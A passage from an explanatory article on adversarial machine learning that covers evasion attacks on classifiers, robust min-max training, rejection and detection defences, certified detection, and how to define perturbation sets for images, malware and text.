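# Robust optimization against evasion attacks: training models whose predictions stay stable under small input changes

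## Evasion attacks and what it means for a prediction to be stable

An evasion attack deliberately changes an input to a trained model already in use, causing a wrong prediction. Spammers alter emails this way and malware writers alter files, while researchers mostly alter photographs. Robust optimization is a family of defences that aims to choose the model's parameters during training so that no small change to an input can alter the prediction, regardless of who makes the change or how. The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes evasion from poisoning by the stage at which the attacker acts. A poisoning attacker tampers with the training data or the model during training, while an evasion attacker changes only the inputs to the finished model.

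The models discussed here are classifiers, which take an input x, a list of numbers, and return one of a fixed set of labels. Most classifiers first compute scores. With two classes, one score is enough. A spam filter, for example, labels an email as spam if its score is above a threshold and as legitimate if it is below. With more classes, the classifier computes one score per class and returns the label with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Training adjusts the parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the scores favour a label other than the true label y. The usual loss for neural networks is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y.

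Spam filtering is the simplest case. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied naive Bayes, then the standard spam-filtering method. A naive Bayes filter gives each word a number, the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and adds up the numbers. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, the filter missed 94 of the spam messages. The researchers then simulated a spammer who knows the filter and can add up to 20 words to each message. When the spammer added the words with the most negative numbers, without deleting any of the original text, the filter missed all 481 spam messages.

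An attack on an image classifier can change a picture so slightly that nobody sees the difference. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that the image network AlexNet classified correctly and computed a faint pattern of pixel changes for each. With the pattern added, AlexNet labelled every photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. They named such altered inputs adversarial examples. The problem is still current, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation that two pictures can look identical but get different labels.

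### Two groups with different questions

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to the 2004 spam paper, and a recent survey, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), gives much the same chronology. Many papers date it ten years too late, to 2014, when the ostrich result appeared at a conference.

The early attacks all worked on linear classifiers, where the score is a weighted sum and the attacker only has to find the largest weights. Researchers could reasonably hope that nonlinear models would be harder to fool. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. But Biggio and Roli point out that this attack suited linear classifiers, so its failure showed little about how the detector would handle a better attack.

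*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, a 2013 conference paper posted online in 2017) treated evasion as an optimization problem in which the attacker makes the "malicious" score as low as possible while staying within a maximum distance of the original file. The attack follows the input gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each input, to find the small changes that affect the score most. The inputs were counts of keywords in PDF files. The attack only added keywords, because an attacker can easily add them to a PDF but can hardly remove any without breaking it. Against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary to leave the widest gap between the classes), 5 to 10 additions were almost always enough to evade detection. Attacks computed on a copy of the detector, trained on 100 files, worked nearly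 as well as those computed on the real one.

Neural networks seemed much more robust at first because their scores were nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient gave the attack little direction. Adding a term that pulled the altered file towards known legitimate files made the attack succeed far more often.

According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues found the same phenomenon while trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected meaningful changes, such as a different background or a differently shaped object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

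The two starting points led to two versions of the attack. One looks for the smallest change that flips the label, while the other limits the size of the change and looks for the most confident error within that limit. Biggio and Roli argue that the second suits a security test better, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. Robust optimization also builds this second version into training.

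### How many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why invisible changes can matter, using only a linear score. Let the score be w·x, the sum of each input times its weight. A change δ shifts it by w·δ. If no single input may move by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every input by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, so that every term in w·δ has the same sign. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the shift is ε·m·n.

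A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels gives a linear classifier 3,072 inputs. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and each input can change by up to ε = 8/255 of the pixel range (about 0.031), one input can shift the score by only 0.0003, but all of them together can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the shifts cancel. The average total shift is zero, and its standard deviation is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The worst change shifts the score about 55 times as much as a typical random one, though both move every pixel value by the same amount. An image with a score of 0.5 and a threshold at zero would keep its predicted class under practically any random change, but the worst change would lower its score to −0.46.

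The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the worst shift grows with n and the random one only with √n. Testing a model on noisy inputs is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack. Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while tailored changes about one sixteenth as large reduced it to 0%. Training on random noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ordinary digit network misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, and that networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

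Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same attack to work, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. They changed each input value of the image network GoogLeNet by 0.007 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the predicted label changed. This result supports the linear explanation but does not prove that it is complete. Either way, many small input changes can add up to a large change in the output.

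### The size of a change, and stability at an input

Three definitions of a "small" change are in common use. Each is a norm, a rule that turns the list of changes δ into one number. The table applies all three to two different versions of δ for the same 3,072-input image.

| Norm | Rule | Every input moved by 8/255 | One input moved from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
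| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes (straight-line length) | 1.74 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of absolute changes | 96.4 | 1 |

Which change is bigger depends on the norm. The change to a single input is 32 times larger than the other under ℓ∞, but 96 times smaller under ℓ1. Biggio and Roli note that on images, attacks limited in ℓ2 or ℓ∞ tend to spread a slight blur over all the pixels, while attacks limited in ℓ1 alter a few pixels a lot and look like salt-and-pepper noise. For the PDF files, ℓ1 was the natural choice because it counts the added keywords.

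The perturbation set S is the set of changes that the model must tolerate, and the budget ε is the limit on their size. A typical S contains every change δ whose ℓ∞ norm is at most ε = 8/255. S can also be a set other than a norm ball, such as all changes that add up to ten keywords and remove none.

A prediction is stable at an input x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ in S, where f(x) is the label that the classifier returns. One successful attack disproves stability, but even a thousand failed attacks don't prove it, because a proof has to cover all of S. This is easy for the linear score above, but much harder for deep networks. No allowed change shifts the linear score by more than 0.96, so any input whose score is further than that from the threshold is stable.

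A stable prediction can also be wrong. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with provable stability, that a certificate (a proof of stability at one input) for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that the prediction stays wrong for nearby inputs. In the extreme case, a spam filter that labels every message legitimate is perfectly stable, because no attack can change its output. On the linguistics mailing list, where 83% of the messages are legitimate, this filter would have 83% accuracy but never catch any spam.

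### Clean, robust and certified accuracy

A useful score therefore has to count correctness and stability together. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every change in S, so that the prediction is both correct and stable. The two are equal when the budget is zero.

Nobody can usually compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, so people approach it from two sides. Running an attack gives a number that is too high or just right, because the attack may have missed some changes that work. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs where the prediction is correct and someone has proved it stable, gives a number that is too low or just right. So, for the same test inputs and the same perturbation set:

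certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack causes it to misclassify 300 of those, and a proof method certifies 480 as robust. Clean accuracy is 85%, and robust accuracy lies between 48% and 55%. The remaining 70 images are undecided because the attack failed on them but the proof method could not certify them. A stronger attack or a better proof would settle each one. A paper that reports this model's robust accuracy as 55% is reporting an upper bound.

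### From the average loss to the worst loss

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data, which in practice means the training set. Nothing in this formula refers to the neighbourhood of x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the neighbourhood in by letting an adversary alter each input before the loss is taken:

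min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The min-max objective consists of two nested problems. In the inner maximization, the attacker takes the parameters as fixed and finds the allowed change to an input that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for parameters that keep the average of those worst losses small. The worst change is specific to each input and shifts whenever the parameters change.

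Ordinary training and the min-max objective can select different parameters. Suppose, as an invented example, that on an image with ten possible labels, parameters A give a loss of 0.05 without any change and 3.0 under the worst allowed change, while parameters B give 0.30 and 0.60. Ordinary training selects A because its loss on the unchanged image is lower, whereas the min-max objective selects B because its worst-case loss is lower. A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the true label has a probability above one half, so B classifies the image correctly under every allowed change. Under the worst change, A gives the true label a probability of only 5%, so A misclassifies the image as another label.

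Formulations like this have a long history in robust optimization, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. Min-max methods had also appeared in machine learning by 2013, when Biggio and colleagues mentioned them along with more general games in which attacker and defender have different goals. Biggio and colleagues objected that realistic constraints on attackers were too complicated for the existing game-theoretic methods.

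The spam study had used such a game. Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer a cost for each added word, worked out the spammer's best strategy, and built a filter to counter it. Under attack, that filter missed 93 spam messages, about as many as the old one had missed when there was no attack. But when they let both sides keep adapting, the word-adding game never settled. Once spammers used certain words heavily, the retrained filter stopped treating those words as signs of legitimate mail. Spammers then dropped them, and the words became useful again.

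The min-max objective avoids that cycle because it models only the set S of allowed input changes, not the attacker's motives or habits. If the worst loss over S at an input is small enough, no attack in S can succeed there, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. I think this guarantee is the main attraction of the approach, but it has two weak points. It doesn't cover changes outside S, and it requires the true maximum loss, which training can only approximate for deep networks.

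The next sections follow the order of the work: choosing this defence over rejection and detection, defining S, checking that a stable and accurate model can exist, training it, proving its stability where possible, and measuring what the model gained and lost.

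## Choosing between stable predictions, rejection and detection

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that encounters an altered "speed limit 60" sign. The car's software can respond in three ways. A robust classifier returns "60" despite the alteration. A classifier with a rejection option returns no label, usually because the image lies far from the training data or because no class scores high enough. A detector separately tests the image for tampering and flags it, leaving the classifier unchanged.

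Of the three defences, only the robust classifier gives the car a speed limit. If the input is rejected or flagged, a person has to step in or the car has to fall back on a safe default. Rejection and detection overlap, since most detectors exist to trigger a rejection, and researchers often use the two words interchangeably. The bigger difference is that a robust classifier must return the right label, while the other two defences may return none.

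### Margins and enclosures

Biggio and Roli describe robust optimization as putting a margin between the classes, with a shape that depends on the input changes the designer expects. They describe rejection as drawing a tight boundary around each class's training data and rejecting everything outside it.

Suppose each input is a single number, and the training inputs of class A lie between 0 and 4 and those of class B between 6 and 10. An ordinary classifier may put its boundary at 4.2, because that already separates the training data. Adding 0.3 to an A input of 4 then changes its label to B. Robust optimization with a budget of 1 moves the boundary to 5, so every training input keeps its label under any allowed change. But both classifiers label an input of 30 as B, although no training input is near it.

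Inputs like the one at 30 are called blind-spot inputs. Training data are so scarce around them that the training algorithm can assign the region to any class without raising the loss much. An attacker who can make large changes can search such regions for inputs that the classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Rejecting any input more than 0.5 away from the training inputs stops this attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 gives the attacker fewer accepted inputs to choose from, but the classifier then also rejects a legitimate class A input at 4.2.

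Neither defence helps if the attacker moves an A input to 7, where it is identical to a genuine B. Biggio and Roli point out that no learning algorithm can separate inputs with indistinguishable features. In a deep network this can happen even when the pictures look different, because a large enough change can give an altered image the same internal features as training images of another class. A rejection rule that uses those features will accept the image. The remedy is to retrain or redesign the deeper layers, which means changing the classifier itself.

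### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many researchers turned to detection because spotting an altered input seemed easier than classifying it. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that one can turn a detector that withstands changes of size ε into a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2.

For the proof, a detector counts as robust at an input x if it accepts x and labels it correctly, and if it either returns the correct label or refuses for every input within distance ε of x. A detector that refuses everything is not robust because it doesn't accept x. The distance can be any metric, such as the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of the change.

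Now suppose that an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, x̂. The new classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it refuses, search for any input x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the label of x′.

A label from step 1 is correct because x̂ lies within ε of x, where the detector never accepts an input with a wrong label. The search in step 2 always succeeds because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different accepted input x′, its label is also correct, because x′ is at most ε/2 from x̂ and therefore at most ε from x. With ε = 8/255, the attacker can change the input by up to 4/255 and the search can change it by up to another 4/255.

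The argument holds at every x where the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the detector's at ε. Clean accuracy does not fall either. Tramèr compares the result to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The construction is useless as a practical defence because it requires finding an input near x̂ that the network accepts. The inputs that a deep network accepts form an irregular region, and finding one near x̂ is a non-convex optimization problem, in which following the gradient can get stuck before reaching one. Exhaustive search is infeasible because even with only two candidate values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image, there are 2^3,072 combinations to try.

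Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting an input if the classifier gives any point within ε/2 of it a different label. The detector's clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy, because it rejects every clean input whose prediction is unstable.

A model that is allowed to reject inputs can therefore handle about twice the perturbation budget of one that must classify every input. Results with proven guarantees closely match this ratio. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, the leading certified classifier reached 39% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

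### Checking published detectors against the theorem

The theorem is still a good check on claims about detectors. The constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, only more computation when it is used, and nobody knows how to make a classifier robust by adding computation alone. Classifiers built by adversarial training (training on altered inputs that an attack generates anew at each step) can already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but they still fail on many test images, which suggests that they lack data more than computing power. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as a classifier with 90% at 4/255, where the best classifier at the time reached about 79%.

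Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly had 75% robust accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known one had 30%. An evaluation of a detector for handwritten digits allowed ℓ2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. Most designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector. The theorem can't prove such claims false, but other researchers broke many of these detectors with stronger attacks.

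The check relies on the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply to stickers, whose usual size measure (the number of adjacent pixels covered) doesn't satisfy that inequality. A detector for stickers could therefore be much better than any classifier without contradicting the theorem.

More recent detectors borrow from robust optimization. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copied a trained classifier and trained the copy, which they call a verifier, on altered images designed to mislead both networks. Their system refuses an image if the verifier gives too little probability to the classifier's label. They set the threshold to refuse about 5% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 57% of the successful attacks on the classifier still got past the verifier when the attacker took it into account. Four simpler detectors let through 98% to 100%. In a separate comparison,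 a verifier trained without attacks let through 99.8%, so nearly all of the protection came from that training. An ℓ2 attack, a type not used in training, got through 96% of the time.

These figures easily pass the plausibility check. Catching 43% of attacks on a classifier with 93% clean accuracy gives roughly 40% robust accuracy with detection. This is equivalent to a classifier with 40% robust accuracy at 4/255. By the converse theorem, the 2021 classifier with 79% robust accuracy would already give a much better detector if someone could run the search.

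### The cost of refusing honest inputs

Attacks are rare in most applications, so even a detector with a low false rejection rate can reject far more legitimate inputs than attacks. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate inputs. It then rejects about 10,000 legitimate inputs, and even if it catches all 10 attacks, only about one rejection in 1,000 is an attack. A reviewer who spends one minute on each rejected input needs 167 hours to check them all. At the 5% rate common in research papers, the detector rejects about 50,000 legitimate inputs. To reject only as many legitimate inputs as there are attacks, it would need a false rejection rate of 0.001%.

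Whether this is worthwhile depends on how harmful errors are compared with refusals. *ATRO* (2020), a method for adversarial training with a rejection option, uses a rule for two classes that assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label, c to a refusal and 0 to a correct label. If a label has probability p of being wrong, returning it has an expected loss of p, so refusing is better when p is greater than c. Refusing can only help if c is below 1/2, because the more likely of two labels is wrong at most half the time. In the example above, the false refusals add 10,000c to the total loss and the ten caught attacks remove 10. The detector therefore reduces the total loss only if c is below 0.001, meaning that a missed attack does more than 1,000 times the damage of a refusal. That may well be true for a system that guards a bank vault, but it is unlikely for one that labels a photo album.

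Robust classifiers are also less accurate on unaltered inputs. Vashagh and Razavi-Far made their verifier by training a copy of an ordinary classifier on attacks, which reduced its accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 93.4% to 85.7%. If the verifier were used as the classifier, it would make about 77,000 more errors per million unaltered inputs. Nobody would notice these wrong labels, whereas a rejection at least alerts someone.

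Better algorithms can improve the balance but not remove the conflict. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) proves that ordinary performance trades off against robustness no matter which algorithm chooses the inputs to refuse. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) gives a rate for a related problem, in which a learner handles T inputs one after another and an adversary inserts corrupted ones. For any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces the learner either to mislabel about T^α inputs or to refuse about T^(1−α) uncorrupted ones. For a million inputs and α = 1/2, that is about 1,000 wrong labels or 1,000 refusals, up to a constant factor.

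### Certified detection for existing classifiers

Detectors appeal most to people who can't retrain the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) presents detectors for that case, and some of their refusals come with a proof. The proofs cover successful attacks within an ℓ2 budget, regardless of how the attacker found them.

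The idea is that a small change can't produce a confident error. Let q(x) be the margin at the original input and q(x̂) the margin at the altered one, where a different class is now ahead. The attack has to wipe out the old lead and build the new one, so it shifts the gap between the scores by at least q(x) + q(x̂). If the network has Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change, then a change of ℓ2 size ε can shift a gap between two scores by at most √2·L·ε. It follows that

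q(x̂) ≤ √2·L·ε − q(x)

The detector has no access to the original input, but q(x) is never negative. It can therefore catch every successful attack within the budget by rejecting every input whose margin is at most √2·L·ε. For L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the threshold is about 0.42.

The same inequality shows that a clean input passes this detector only if its prediction is provably stable within ε. The false rejection rate therefore measures how unstable the classifier is. On SortNet, a network built to have L = 1, the detector caught every attack on CIFAR-10, but it also rejected 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3 and 95% at 1.0.

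Zhang and colleagues compare the 31.5% with 59% for an older rule, which refuses an input if its certified radius (the distance within which its prediction is provably stable) is below ε. But their own formula defines the certified radius as the margin divided by √2·L, so both rules should refuse the same images. The advantage probably comes from a difference in implementation.

For ordinary networks, nobody can compute a useful value of L, so the detectors estimate it near each input. They run a short attack on the incoming image to find a nearby point with a different label and measure how fast the margin changes. One version also moves from the image to a nearby point with a high margin, called the local centroid, and rejects images that lie too far from their centroid. The table gives results for this version. The last column shows the share of successful attacks that the detector rejected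 and whose estimate of L was high enough for the proof to hold.

| Classifier | ℓ2 budget | Attacks refused | Honest images refused | Attacks refused with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 100% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| VGG16 on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.5 | 99.6% | 32.2% | not given |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 63.0% |
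| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 77.5% |

The detector works well against tiny changes to ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.5, it rejects almost every image unless the classifier has been adversarially trained, which cuts false rejections by about two thirds. So the detector works much better on a robust classifier, even though it is meant for classifiers that can't be retrained. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, it caught every attack on the ordinary VGG16 but rejected 90.5% of clean images.

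The partial guarantee is also of limited use in practice, because checking whether the proof covers a particular refusal requires the original image, which a defender has in a laboratory but not in use. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack that aims for the largest possible wrong margin. On ImageNet, at most 0.9% of attempts both fooled the classifier and got past the centroid detector, so the defense still worked in practice. But at a budget of 0.1, the proof covered only 11.6% of the successful attacks. A more cautious estimate of L raised this to 92.6%, but it also caused more false rejections and almost doubled the running time.

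### Robust classifiers that may abstain

A builder who can retrain the model can combine these strategies. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw (2019) started from an adversarially trained classifier that refuses every input within a fixed distance of the decision boundary. Training the classifier and its refusal region together made it more accurate and more robust than adding the refusal rule afterwards. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) trained networks with several "abstain" classes and proved for many inputs that every allowed change leads to either the right class or an abstain class. Adding the classes alone didn't work, so they adjusted the training to make the network use all of them.

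Chen and colleagues object to the usual scoring of such classifiers, in which refusing an altered input carries no penalty. An attacker could then disable the car's sign reader by triggering refusals with changes far too small to cause an error. They found this weakness in an earlier method called CCAT. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.4 allowed, CCAT had 75.5% robust accuracy by the usual scoring, but for 99.3% of the test images a change of at most 0.02 could trigger a refusal.

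One proposal penalizes refusal less as the change to the input grows, so the classifier should label slightly altered inputs but may refuse heavily altered ones. Suppose every honest input lies at least 3ε/4 from the decision boundary and the classifier refuses anything within ε/4 of it. A change smaller than ε/2 leaves the input more than ε/4 from the boundary, so the classifier still returns the right label. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker has to move the input more than ε/4 past the boundary, which takes the whole budget ε. Without the refusal zone, a change of just over 3ε/4 could be enough.

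Their method, CPR, approximates this zone by running a short attack on each incoming input and refusing the input if the label flips. The CIFAR-10 test allowed changes of up to 8/255 and counted two kinds of failure: accepting a wrong label, and refusing an input changed by no more than a tenth of that limit. CPR on top of a robust classifier failed on 42.9% of images, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative, a robust classifier that refuses when its confidence is low. Both refused about 5% of the unaltered images that they would have classified correctly. Abstaining helps, but the classifier still fails on most images when attacks go well beyond its training budget. At 16/255, twice that budget, the failure rates were 78.1% and 84.9%.

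Rejecting low-confidence inputs works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) tested six adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that higher robust accuracy often didn't improve rejection. Under a strong attack at 8/255, three leading methods could label only 18% to 26% of the images while keeping the error risk at 5%.

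The EV-AT training method has the network output an amount of evidence for each class and penalizes any shift in that evidence under attack. Its accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier compromise. It also lowered a score for accepted errors, averaged over all refusal thresholds, from 7.68 to 6.52. Refusals improved more than accuracy, which suggests that a builder who plans to let a model refuse inputs should train for it from the start.

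### Matching the strategy to the situation

The choice often depends on what can happen after the system refuses an input. Zhang and colleagues suggest human review for content moderation, a second login factor for face recognition and a safe stop for self-driving cars. The choice also depends on speed. They put the limit for a driving system at tens of milliseconds, but their centroid detector takes about 420 milliseconds per ImageNet photograph on an older graphics processor, which is acceptable for moderating uploads but too slow for reading road signs.

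If retraining is possible, the robust classifier is usually a sensible place to start. It is the only option that returns a correct label under attack, and both the centroid detector and CPR benefit from being built on one. The builder can add a refusal rule later if someone is available to handle the refused inputs.

| Strategy | Reviewer or fallback for refusals | Cost of delay | Attack size | Retraining |
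|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust classifier alone | not needed | can be high, since every input gets a label at once | within the training budget | required |
| Rejection of unusual inputs | needed | must be low | large changes that lead into blind spots | often unnecessary |
| Detector on an existing classifier | needed, with capacity for many false alarms | must be low | very small, within a declared budget | unnecessary, but robust training cuts false alarms |
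| Robust classifier that may abstain | needed for a small share of honest inputs | can be moderate | small changes get a label, somewhat larger ones a refusal | required |

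## Defining which input changes the model must tolerate

The min-max objective protects a model only against input changes that belong to the perturbation set S, so the builder must choose S before training. The builder usually starts with a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that nobody can properly test a defence without one. If the threat model sets only vague limits on the attacker, critics can either never refute the defence or refute it trivially, for example by replacing the whole image.

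The attacker's goal determines which errors the model must resist. A malware writer wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and usually gains nothing when a harmless file is flagged as malicious, so the model's builder may require stable predictions for malicious files only.

The attacker's abilities determine S. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) ask which features the attacker can change, how far, and under what constraints. Some features can't change independently. In network traffic, for example, the total number of bytes equals the number of packets times their average size. If S lets all three vary freely, it includes traffic that nobody could send, and the model may lose accuracy by learning to tolerate it. The change also has to affect the model's input. Biggio and Roli point out that adding code that never runs does nothing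 against a detector that monitors programs while they run.

Researchers describe the attacker's knowledge as white-box (full access to the model), black-box (no knowledge of its internals, but usually the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs) or gray-box (something in between). Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper whose white-box attacker knows the training data and another whose attacker doesn't. A threat model should therefore list what the attacker knows.

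The attacker's knowledge doesn't change S in robust optimization. The inner maximization looks for the worst change in S whether or not a particular attacker could find it, so it in effect assumes that the attacker knows everything. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same assumption for testing, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that security shouldn't depend on a secret design. They accept small secrets that the defender can easily replace and the attacker can't extract, such as new random numbers for each input. A fixed random vector added to the model's output would not qualify, because an attacker could find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

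### Standard budgets for images

Photographs have no natural equivalent of "add keywords but don't remove any", so most image research uses norm balls with agreed budgets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of robust image classifiers with the budgets below. These budgets come from earlier papers, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same throughout S. The last two columns give the largest change each budget allows under the other norm. The ImageNet row assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size.

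| Dataset | Budget | Largest change to one value | Largest ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.09 |

If an attacker changes all n values of an input by the ℓ∞ limit ε, the sum of squares is n·ε² and the ℓ2 length of the change is ε·√n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, this gives the 1.74 from the first section, more than three times the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But the ℓ2 budget allows an attacker to change a single value by half the pixel range, which is 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Each budget allows changes that the other excludes, so a model that is stable under one may fail under the other.

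The largest ℓ2 length a budget allows also depends on the number of values in the image. The ImageNet budget per value is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but it allows an ℓ2 length 3.5 times as great because ImageNet images have 49 times as many values.

Altered pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, so an attacker can't brighten a pixel that is already white. Biggio and Roli write this as a box constraint, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each input value. Box constraints can also describe much less uniform sets, because the limits can differ from one input value to the next.

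### Malware, text and patches

For the PDF detector described earlier, whose attacker could only add keywords, the builder can set the lower limit of each keyword count to its original value. With at most ten additions, S contains every list of whole numbers δ that has no negative entries and adds up to ten or less. An ordinary ℓ1 ball with a budget of ten would also contain removals, which would break many files. (An Android malware detector in a later section has similar constraints.)

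Text needs a different construction, because nobody can add 0.03 to a word. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, use three kinds of set for training language models:

- a norm ball around the text's embeddings, the lists of numbers by which the model represents words or parts of words
- a list of character edits, such as typing errors
- a list of reworded versions written by a language model

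The ball around a text's embedding is convenient because attacks can follow the gradient inside it, but most points in it don't correspond to any real text. It can also miss realistic changes, because a single typo may cause the model to split a word into different pieces, which moves its embedding far away. A list of allowed edits covers such cases but grows quickly with the number of edits allowed. In a text of 40 lowercase letters, an attacker can replace one letter in 40 × 25 = 1,000 ways and two letters in 487,500 ways.

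Sets built from synonym lists grow even faster. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5^20 versions of the sentence, or about 95 trillion. Whoever builds the set also has to check that the substitutes preserve the label. Words that appear in similar contexts often have nearby embeddings, so a set based on embedding distance may allow "bad" to replace "good", which would reverse the meaning of a film review.

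Patches and stickers make large changes in a small area. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels on a CIFAR-10 image covers only 75 of the 3,072 values, but the attacker can set each of them to any value between 0 and 1, so one value can change by up to 32 times the standard ℓ∞ budget. Pixels outside the patch can't change, so their lower and upper limits in the box constraints are equal. If the attacker can choose where the patch goes, S has to include patches at all 28 × 28 = 784 positions.

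### What a narrow set leaves open

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, showed that a norm ball can cover very few of the input changes a model should tolerate. They tested the best defended classifier of the time for MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had trained it to tolerate ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and nobody had broken it within that limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background, leaving the digit and the pixels right next to it alone, the digits remained perfectly readable but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle, which required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

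A larger ε wouldn't have solved the problem, because a norm ball big enough to contain the background changes would also contain images of other digits. Even a harmless one-pixel shift of the whole picture is a large change under any of the usual norms. To cover such attacks, the builder has to add these particular changes to S instead of enlarging the ball in every direction.

### What goes wrong when the set is too wide

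The min-max objective keeps the original label y for every input in S. If S includes changes that turn a 3 into a 5, training teaches the model to label the 5 as a 3. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues called this excessive invariance and tested for it on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020).

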